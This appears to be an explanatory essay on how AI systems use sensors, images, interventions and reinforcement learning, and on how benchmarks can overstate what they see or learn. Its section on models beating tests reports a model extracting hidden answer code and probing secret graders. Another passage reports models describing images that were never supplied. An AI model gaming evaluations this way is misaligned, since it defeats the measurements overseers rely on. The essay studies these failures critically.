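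When a system can read a sensor directly, the reading has some clear advantages over a written report. A log entry of −18 degrees at six in the morning depends on an employee, who may have rounded the figure, copied yesterday's or written what the rules required. The sensor's reading doesn't depend on that employee, and the system can take another whenever it needs to. However, the employee might have noticed something the sensor doesn't measure, such as an open door.

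To use the reading, the system has to make assumptions about the thermometer. A simple model of measurement is

reading = true value + offset + random error

If a thermometer's random error is typically half a degree and differs independently from one reading to the next, averaging 25 readings reduces the typical random error to a tenth of a degree. Averaging doesn't reduce an offset of two degrees, because every reading shares it, just as copies of a web page share its errors. A second thermometer can reveal the offset, unless someone calibrated it against the first. A known reference, such as melting ice at 0 degrees, can also reveal it.

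Relying on the reading also means assuming that the sensor is in the right cold store, reports in the expected unit and hasn't been repeating an old value since its connection failed. The model usually gets the location and unit only from a developer's description of the tool, so interpreting a physical reading still depends on testimony. A timestamp would help reveal an old value, but only if it records when the sensor took the measurement, not when the software answered the request.

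Unlike a sensor, a live database can be accurate about its own contents and still be wrong about the world. If a warehouse's stock table lists twelve boxes, a query will return twelve, even after someone has removed a box without recording it. The system also has to check whether it is reading the current table or a copy from last night.

Database queries can go wrong in the same way as the Friday program. Suppose a company has 1,000 orders, of which 900 have the status "shipped", 60 are "pending" and 40 have no status. To count the orders not marked as shipped, a model may write a query for all rows whose status is different from "shipped". In SQL, the standard language for database queries, comparing a missing value with "shipped" gives neither true nor false, so the query runs without an error but leaves out the 40 blank rows and returns 60 orders instead of 100. Also counting the shipped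 orders and the total would expose the omission, because 900 and 60 do not add up to 1,000.

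## What do images add, and do models use them?

A camera takes measurements, as a thermometer does, but it records a grid of colour values, and the model has to work out what was in front of the lens. Images can give a system facts that nobody has written down, such as how many branches the tree outside a user's window has lost. But a model can also answer many questions about a picture from what it already expects, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often do this.

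### From pixels to input

A common design cuts a square image 336 pixels wide into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so a patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a new list of numbers that also depends on the other patches. The list for a patch of brown fur can therefore reflect that the fur is on a dog's leg.

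The language model works with lists of a different kind, the ones that represent tokens, so a further step converts the encoder's output:

hᵢ = W zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the encoder's list for patch i, W is a grid of weights set in training, and hᵢ is a list the same length as a token's. This step is called projection, and some systems use a small neural network instead of W. The model then processes the 576 image inputs together with the question and predicts the answer token by token, as it does for a text-only question.

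Some developers attach a vision encoder to a model already trained on text, while others train on text and images together from the start. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that in both cases the model may approach a picture with strong expectations learned from text.

Small details can get lost when an image is shrunk. A photo 4,000 pixels wide has to shrink to about a twelfth of its width to fit the square, so a leg 100 pixels across ends up about eight pixels wide, less than one patch. Many systems accept more patches than this, but all have some limit.

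Models take in sound in much the same way as images. An audio encoder turns short stretches of a recording into lists of numbers, and a projection converts these into a form the language model can process.

### What captions teach an encoder

Many vision encoders learn from images with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Its training resembles embedding search, with one encoder for images and another for text. The training procedure takes a batch of captioned images and scores every image against every caption. For image i, the loss is

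loss = − log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the score of image i with caption j. The loss falls when an image scores higher with its own caption than with the others, so the encoder learns whatever helps to match them. If the captions are "a dog on a beach", "a red bus" and "two people at a wedding", recognising dogs and buses helps a great deal. Counting the dog's legs doesn't, because hardly anyone writes in a caption that a dog has four. Captions are testimony, and what people choose to mention in them influences what the encoder picks out.

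Vision encoders can still capture details that captions leave out. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to count an animal's legs from the output of vision encoders, and it was right 95.26 per cent of the time. So when a model miscounts legs, the encoder may not be the cause.

### Photographs and pictures of words

Only some images provide perceptual evidence. A photograph of a cat does, because light from the cat formed it. A picture of the words "there is a cat here" provides propositional evidence, which is a statement that may be true or false. A screenshot of a news article is also testimony, even though it reaches the model through the vision encoder.

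*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of evidence models follow. Each of its 8,000 samples contained an image, a recording and a typed sentence that contradicted each other, such as a dog in the image, a cat in the recording and a sheep in the sentence. The image was either a photograph or a picture of words, and the recording was either a real sound or a spoken claim. The question didn't mention seeing or hearing. Another model, GPT-5.4 nano, sorted the answers by the source they matched, and the researchers agreed with it on 97.1 per cent of the 800 they checked.

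The September 2026 study tested five models that accept all three kinds of input, each on four combinations of evidence. In 18 of the 20 cases, the model's most common answer matched the image. Both exceptions were cases where Qwen2.5-Omni was shown pictures of words. Most models followed photographs more often than pictures of words. When the recording was a spoken claim, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image 49.7 per cent of the time if it was a photograph and 12.7 per cent if it showed words.

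Gemma 4 appeared to do the opposite when the image came first, following pictures of words about 76 per cent of the time and photographs 55 to 62 per cent. But averaged over all six possible orders of the inputs, it followed photographs more often.

Photographs and pictures of words never competed directly, because each sample had only one image. The samples in which all three sources were verbal claims allow a better comparison, because the sentences came from the same kind of template and differed mainly in whether they were typed, spoken or shown as an image. Averaged over the six possible orders of the sources, Gemma 4 followed the picture of words 46.5 per cent of the time, the typed sentence 24.7 per cent and the spoken one 12.0 per cent. So it gave extra weight to the image even when the image showed only a sentence.

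For sound, models usually showed the opposite preference, following spoken claims more than real noises. Piao and colleagues suggest the difference arises because audio encoders are often first trained to recognise speech, and so learn to extract words. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the encoders.

No source in these samples was more reliable than another, so the best response was to point out the conflict. When all the evidence was verbal, Qwen2.5-Omni did this or declined to choose in 60.1 per cent of cases. No other model did so in more than 13.6 per cent.

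### What text already teaches about the senses

A text-only model has read a great deal about lemons but has never seen one. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how much models know about sensory experience. They asked four OpenAI models to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience each of 3,611 words through the five usual senses and through interoception, the perception of states inside the body, such as hunger. They then compared the models' ratings with human ratings.

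GPT-4's ratings for vision had a correlation of 0.690 with human ratings, almost the same as the correlation between two groups of ten people (0.696). GPT-4o, which takes in more kinds of input, reached only 0.439. It also did worse than GPT-4 on touch, but better on interoception. For smell, both models had a correlation of about 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.56 between groups of people. Neither model has had smell as an input, so written descriptions must have been enough for this task.

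The comparison is weaker evidence about visual training. Lee and colleagues list GPT-4 as a model that also accepts images, and OpenAI hasn't published the size or training data of either model. GPT-3.5, the only text-only model, scored 0.360 on vision, much worse than GPT-4 but slightly better than GPT-4o mini (0.332), which accepts images. Rating words is also a rather indirect test of visual knowledge.

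Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They gave the same 1,400 multiple-choice questions, without pictures, to text-only models and to the vision models that developers had built on them. One question was which of persimmon, banana, pear and pineapple has the roughest skin. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the text-only model and then for the vision model.

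| Text-only model | Vision model | All questions | Visual | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 38.3 → 41.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 43.0 → 45.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 49.4 → 51.0 | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 62.3 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |

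The average gain was 2.3 points, which Yang and colleagues rightly describe as no clear advantage. But all four vision models improved on the visual questions, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. The gain may not come from images, because the vision models were also trained further in other ways.

People answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69 per cent correctly. The gap was entirely in the visual questions, many of which require imagining a movement. One asks which way the bottom half of a 3 opens after a horizontal cut. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose up, but the answer is left. Models can rarely learn this sort of thing from captioned photographs, so the test may measure spatial reasoning more than knowledge of what things look like. Further training on the benchmark's own text questions raised GPT-4o mini from 58.2 to 79.3 per cent, a much larger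 gain than any vision model achieved, but it didn't noticeably help the Qwen2 models.

By contrast, a second task in the same study gave some evidence that learning from images from the start can improve how a model represents visual words. The task tested whether a model's internal list of numbers for a sensory word was closer to that of a synonym than to that of an antonym, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. CLIP scored highest on visual words, at 75.4 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent for the text-only model BERT. But BERT did better than CLIP on words for the other senses and overall, and a version of BERT with visual training scored lower than BERT itself on visual words.

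Human cases suggest that language has limits here. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people blind from birth can learn about shape, texture and size through descriptions, but have difficulty sorting animals by colour. (Blind people can also touch and hear things, which text-only models can't, and whether images give a model's words their meaning is a separate question.)

Overall, there is little sign that visual training taught these models much general knowledge that they could use in text. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have gained more. None of these tests included pictures, so they didn't measure the more obvious benefit of images, which is information about the particular thing in view.

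### Taking the image away

The simplest way to find out whether a question needs its picture is to leave the picture out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with six widely used tests and four models, namely OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3). For each model and test they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

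The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. On individual tests, they kept between 60 and 99 per cent, with medical tests near the top of that range.

Withholding images is a better test of the questions than of how models use images. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly with images and 45 per cent without. Its score is 75 per cent, because 45 is three-quarters of 60. Random guessing alone would get 25 per cent of the questions right, and the other correct answers without images may come from clues in the questions or from having seen the test in training. The model might still use every image it receives, so the score doesn't mean that it ignores three-quarters of them.

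Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can do well on an image test without seeing the images. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on the public questions of ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions it hadn't seen, it beat the leading vision models and scored over ten percentage points higher than radiologists on average. The radiologists presumably hadn't practised on thousands of similar questions, so the comparison doesn't show who is better at reading X-rays. But it does show that high scores on an image test, including the FACTS image scores, aren't evidence that models use the images until somebody has tried the test without them.

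In another test, the researchers asked the models about images they hadn't provided, across 20 subject areas. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. Adding instructions like those test developers often use raised the rate to 90 to 100 per cent for most models. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. A user whose photo of a mole fails to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

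GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told there was no image and asked to guess than when it answered as if it had one. Asadi and colleagues take this as a hint that the two cases involve different mechanisms. The instruction may also have made the model more cautious.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why ordinary training allows this. A model that ignores the image but predicts the answer as well as it can from the question has a slightly higher loss than one that uses both:

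extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is the average uncertainty about the answer A, first given only the question Q and then given the image V as well. Suppose a training set asks how many legs a dog has, and the answer is four in 99% of pictures and three in the rest. A model that ignores the image can assign those probabilities and have an extra loss of only 0.06. If the question is whether the dog is black or brown, and both are equally common, the extra loss is 0.69. Using the image can therefore reduce the loss over ten times as much on the colour question, so training pushes the model much more strongly to use the image there.

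The same paper reports that at least one of five commercial models could answer 46.1 per cent of its questions without the image. The contribution of the image varied widely across its ten subject areas, from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. Some questions evidently do make models use the picture. (Models can also learn to decline when an image is missing.)

### Changing the image

A picture of a five-legged dog can test whether a model uses the image or relies on what it already knows about dogs. Vo and colleagues made 91 pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini counted the legs correctly only 2.12 per cent of the time on average, although they had scored 100 per cent on a set of unaltered pictures. Across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, they averaged 17.05 per cent, and 75.7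 per cent of their answers would have been right for the usual version. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9 per cent on the normal pictures but 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. Two openly available models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6 and 62.1 per cent.

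These figures are much higher than those from 2025, but the two tests use different pictures, and a giraffe with five heads is easier to notice than a bird with an extra leg. The newer test also offered four answers to choose from, which probably made little difference, since accuracy on altered pictures was 46.8 per cent when the models had to supply the number themselves. The researchers switched off reasoning for the main results, and switching it on for four of the open models added 3.8 points.

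Several findings suggest that expectation, more than poor counting, causes most of the errors. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, 77 per cent of their answers gave the usual number. They gave the usual number more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the model must recognise the parrot in the picture and then recall how many legs parrots have. This may also explain why models that rely on photographs over typed sentences can still miss a dog's fifth leg. They would use the photograph to identify the dog, but recall the number of legs from memory.

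Relying on a strong expectation can be reasonable. Suppose one dog picture in a million shows five legs, and a quick look gives the answer five for 99 per cent of five-legged dogs and 1 per cent of four-legged dogs. Seeing five then multiplies the odds of five legs by 99, to about 1 in 10,000, so four is still the better answer. Now suppose the viewer is warned that some pictures are digitally altered, and so expects one dog in ten to have five legs. The same look gives odds of 1/9 × 99 = 11, or a 92 per cent probability that the dog has five legs. Alzahrani and colleagues gave their models such a warning and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent, so reasonable caution about rare sights probably explains few of the errors.

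Altered pictures can't show whether a model's expectation came from text or from other images. A model may have read that dogs have four legs, but it has also seen many photographs of four-legged dogs. Sometimes the expectation comes from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids of dots or tally marks that followed a pattern in every cell but one, and asked about that cell. The patterns were new, so the models could not have learned from text what to expect there. They were right 22.4 per cent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern.

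The tests also use deliberately strange pictures, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary photos, where the usual answer is nearly always correct. These errors matter most when someone asks about a picture because something in it may be unusual, as in a medical scan or a safety inspection.

### Cropping and zooming while reasoning

Some systems let a model crop, enlarge or rotate an image before answering. The model generates a tool call or a short program with the coordinates, the scaffold makes the new image, and the vision encoder turns it into new inputs. In the 4,000-pixel photo described earlier, the leg shrank to about eight pixels. If the model crops a 400-pixel square around it and the scaffold shrinks only that square to 336 pixels, the leg is 84 pixels wide and spans six patches. Rotation can help with a page that lies on its side. These edits add nothing that the camera didn't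 record, and they work only if the scaffold has kept the full-size photo.

The model also has to use the tools. When Vo and colleagues gave them to o4-mini, its accuracy on altered pictures rose only from 23.18 to 25.08 per cent. It used the tools on 29.66 per cent of the questions. Even if the entire gain came from those questions, accuracy on them would have risen by only about six points. The researchers attribute the low use to overconfidence. This fits the other results, since a model already confident that the answer is four legs would be unlikely to zoom in.

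Accuracy rose with the time that o4-mini spent using tools. For models that reasoned without tools, longer reasoning helped until accuracy peaked at about 40 per cent. The o4-mini result is a correlation, and the questions on which the model spent more time may have differed from the rest.

A good crop might help more by removing the surroundings than by enlarging the detail. Image resolution had little effect in the 2025 test, but removing the background raised the five models' average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent. Alzahrani and colleagues found a gain of only 4.3 points when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, perhaps because the shape of a leg or a feather often reveals the animal anyway. In both experiments the researchers chose what to remove, but a model would have to choose for itself. The o4-mini test, which used a single model from 2025, is therefore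 weak evidence about how much newer systems gain when they crop more often or choose better regions.

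## What does acting and seeing the result add?

A photograph of a light switch does not show what the switch controls, but someone who can flip it may find out in a second. Intervention, or changing something to see what follows, can settle causal questions that observation alone often leaves open.

### Two switches and a lamp

Suppose a building's log records the positions of two switches, A and B, and whether a lamp is on, every hour for a year. The switches are always both up or both down, and the lamp is on exactly when they are up. The log fits all four wirings in the table equally well, and another year of the same entries would too. Someone standing at the switches can start with both down, raise A alone, lower it, and then raise B alone.

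| Wiring | Only A up | Only B up |
|---|---|---|
| A controls the lamp | on | off |
| B controls the lamp | off | on |
| Either switch is enough | on | on |
| Both must be up | off | off |

Each wiring gives a different pair of results, so two flips tell the four apart. Perhaps, though, neither switch does anything, and a light sensor turns the lamp on at dusk, just when a caretaker raises both switches. The two flips would then give "off" twice in daylight, like the last wiring, but raising both switches at noon would show the difference.

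P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to occur. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X occur. If a single further factor z, such as darkness, influences both X and Y, then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

where the sums run over the possible values of z. In the log, the lamp is on whenever A is up, so P(on | A up) is 1. If a sensor controls the lamp and it is dark half the time, P(on | do(A up)) is only 0.5. Seeing A up is a sign of darkness, but raising A doesn't make it dark.

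Observation is sometimes enough. If the caretaker had occasionally raised the switches by day, the log would show what the lamp did then, and a reader could work out the second probability without touching anything. But the reader would have to know that darkness was the only other factor.

### Learning to experiment from text

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that systems which only fit observed data cannot learn more than associations, written P(Y | X). Text-only models take no actions themselves, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that text is full of other people's interventions. For example, scientific papers report experiments, and a forum post might describe how someone fixed a lamp.

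Such reports are testimony, and they won't help with a building nobody has written about. In that case a system needs to know how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it can learn this passively. They generated random networks of five variables, A to E, that influenced one another, and recorded an expert program as it changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then made the change that would raise a chosen variable the most. They then trained a neural network only to imitate these recordings.

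D never affected E in the recordings, even indirectly, but in the test the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network experimented, discovered the new connection and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. A follow-up experiment confirmed that the network had to intervene during the test and couldn't succeed just by observing.

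The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had learned only by next-token prediction. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. The model was not told which property mattered, but it could change objects to find out. Four worked examples in the prompt covered two of the properties, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could solve the test only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

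This result is fairly modest, because the researchers had selected the examples that worked best and the model chose from a list of actions instead of designing an experiment. Still, it is good evidence against the idea that text can teach only associations. A model can learn from text how to test two switches, but somebody has to flip a particular pair to find out what they do.

### Games without instructions

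*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests this ability with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the keys, the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so that knowledge from text should help as little as possible. The foundation has made 25 of the games public and keeps the rest private for testing.

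Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The score for each completed level depends on the number of actions:

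S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is roughly the median number among people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes five times as many scores 4 per cent. The test stops the model if it goes beyond that. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, finishing only the first as efficiently as the human baseline earns 6.7 per cent of the full score.

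When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness (another name for a scaffold) and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a widely repeated comparison of the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol used the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

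The top score has since reached the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent on 17 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, so comparing these figures with Astra's 62.7 per cent would be unwise.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to predict the patrols and another to compare its predictions with what the game showed. A wrong theory about the guards would therefore show up after a move or two. (Whether agents revise their beliefs when an experiment goes against them is a separate question.)

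These games are easier to investigate than most of the world. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A single trial can therefore be enough to answer a question, whereas a dozen flips of the switch may not be enough if the lamp has a loose wire.

### Remembering what the last move showed

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes mainly from what each harness keeps in the context. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning, which outsiders cannot read, and compacts long histories.

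OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the theory it had been testing. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI ran that test itself, on the easier games, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra on private games, shown in the table in per cent, show an even larger effect.

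| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter runs also cost less, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the game again at every turn. Oddly, on the Standard harness Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model with reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward.

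An agent therefore gains little from an experiment if it loses the conclusion before its next move. The Standard score partly measures how well a model selects what to write down. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a generally intelligent system should cope with it. That seems fair for comparing models, but the adapter is closer to how people use them.

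Some harnesses add more than memory. Researchers hired by the foundation built harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0 on another. The harness probably supplied a strategy that suited only some games, which would mean that part of the knowledge came from its designers.

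### A robot on a production line

Physical objects are less predictable than games. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The model in such a system chooses the robot's movements. People built the line, gave the robot its task and presumably decided what counted as success.

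A failed grip can reveal that a part is oily or stuck to its neighbour, which a photograph may not show. The robot can then try again, which a model that only describes pictures cannot do. The success rate doesn't show how often the robot recovered this way or how often a worker stepped in. Even at a 96 per cent success rate, someone would have to deal with 40 parts in a shift of 1,000.

Sorting parts is also a fixed task, so the result shows that a model can control a robot but gives little evidence about whether it can discover how something works. A closed-loop laboratory is closer to the switch example, because a model picks an experiment, machines carry it out, and the model uses the measurements to pick the next one. People still have to choose the goal and decide what the instruments measure.

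### Keeping the lesson in notes

An agent can keep what it learns by acting after a run ends if the scaffold saves its notes. In a test described in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for the public games and scored 100 with stored notes. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 37.33 without notes and 96.42 with GPT-5.6's manuals. Agno, the software company that published the test, reports that Gemini also used only a third as many output tokens per game.

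The cheaper model learned the rules of these games from manuals, so it knew them by testimony, although the manuals' author had learned them by experiment. Its score of 96.42 therefore doesn't measure how well it learns an unfamiliar game. High scores on the public games prove little anyway, because the foundation has released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

Notes have the advantage that people can read and correct them, but they can also go out of date. If an electrician rewires the building, the next agent to rely on a note that A controls the lamp will try the wrong switch until someone tests the switches again.

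### Putting the results of trials into the weights

Reinforcement learning stores the lesson in the model itself. As NUS News explains, nobody tells the program which actions to take. It gets rewards to pursue and has to discover by trial which actions earn them. For a language model, a simple version of the training step is

Δθ ∝ (r − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is a problem, y is one of the model's attempts, r is the score of that attempt and b is the average score of all its attempts at the problem. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights θ to make the attempt more likely. Suppose the model tries a programming problem eight times and passes the tests twice, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a factor of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failed ones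 less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing. It has to succeed sometimes before this kind of training can help, and its early successes depend largely on what it has learned from text. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and if something can check answers exactly, as program tests and proof checkers do. Building such checkers is expensive, so companies will probably start with profitable fields.

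A developer can have a model generate puzzles similar to those in a test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successes, millions of times over. This makes a high score harder to interpret. The foundation suspects that it has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two older sets of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from finished examples. As evidence, the foundation quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, as in the ARC colour code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned that code. The model could have picked it up from web pages, so this is better evidence of familiarity with the puzzles than of deliberate training.

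In October 2026 Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but 0.42 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on the older puzzles might explain part of the difference, and learning a game by acting may also be harder. Practice might also help explain the near-perfect scores now reported on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones and tries to discount systems that developers have prepared specially for the test. But outsiders can't see what a commercial model practised on, so it is unclear how much GPT-6.2 learned during the games.

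### The case for learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that experience should become the main source of what AI systems know. Human writing contains what people have already found out, they say, so new discoveries have to come from somewhere else. They therefore want future agents to learn continuously over months or years, act in their environments as well as talk, and receive rewards based on the consequences of their actions.

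One of their examples is a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep for months and adjusts its advice. A human rater might reward advice that sounds sensible, but only the sleep data can show whether the advice worked. This seems the most persuasive part of the case.

The Decoder links the essay to Sutton's 2019 argument that the largest advances in AI come from machines that learn with massive computing power and little built-in human knowledge. According to NUS News, Sutton has also predicted that people will come to see large language models as a "momentary fixation".

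*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is less clear about where the rewards would come from. Silver and Sutton propose that human goals should guide how the system selects and combines measurements. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that they don't explain how this would work or which signal should take priority when two conflict. If the user sleeps longer but their resting heart rate rises, somebody has to decide whether the advice was good. The post adds that language can be part of experience too, as when a user says they slept badly because of a noisy neighbour.

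Real-world trials are also slow and sometimes dangerous. A program can restart a game thousands of times a day, but testing a change in someone's sleep may take weeks, and bad advice could harm them. The results on passive learning suggest that a system can learn much of how to experiment from text before it acts. ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to both sides. Models that began with text learned to master unfamiliar games, which makes language models harder to dismiss, but reinforcement learning probably contributed a good deal.

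### When the model learns to beat the test

A model trained on rewards learns to do whatever scores well, which may not be what people wanted. In the training step above, r is 1 for any attempt that passes the tests, whether the model solved the problem or found the expected answer in a hidden file. ARC-AGI-3's formula partly guards against this by limiting the extra credit for finishing a level in suspiciously few moves.

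METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited strategies as cheating, and it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

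| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The highest figure lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

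METR tested the finished model, so its results don't show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. But if a model cheats during training and the checker doesn't detect it, the training step will make the model more likely to cheat again.

In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. The model experimented competently, changing what it submitted and learning from the result, but it learned about the grader rather than the software it was supposed to write. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but it can do so only for the ones it detects.

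## Do answers follow the evidence the system has gathered?

When an agent analyses a file of measurements and gives the right answer, it may have remembered the answer instead of getting it from the file. Or, if the question was multiple choice, it may have ruled out the other options. An agent that relies on memory will be much less useful for a question that nobody has answered yet.

Evidence grounding means that removing or reversing the evidence for an answer changes the answer. Zhang and Li prove that reading the record of a single run, however closely, cannot establish this. For any run, two agents could take the same steps on the original file and give the same answer, but if the file changed, one would update its answer and the other would repeat it. Telling them apart requires changing the file and running the agent again. Tests that withhold the image from a question about it also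 remove evidence, but reversing the evidence reveals more, because the data then support a specific different answer.

### Changing the data

Zhang and Li took their main questions from BAISBench, a test built on published single-cell studies, which measure how active thousands of genes are in individual cells. Only 22 of its 193 multiple-choice questions could be answered with one simple statistic computed from the supplied files. For four of those, the data didn't support the official answer, which left 18.

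For each question, the researchers made three altered versions of the data. The first shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples but left the evidence intact. The second removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the relevant gene. The third reversed the evidence so that the data supported a different option. The researchers chose the statistic in advance and recomputed it on every file. During development, one agent had discovered a swap by reading an old file name in a compressed file's header, so the researchers rewrote all the files with the same software. The agents had no web access and started afresh on each version.

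Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) combines the results:

EGA = P[a(E) = c and (a(E₋) ≠ a(E) or flag(E₋)) and a(Eᵣ) = c′]

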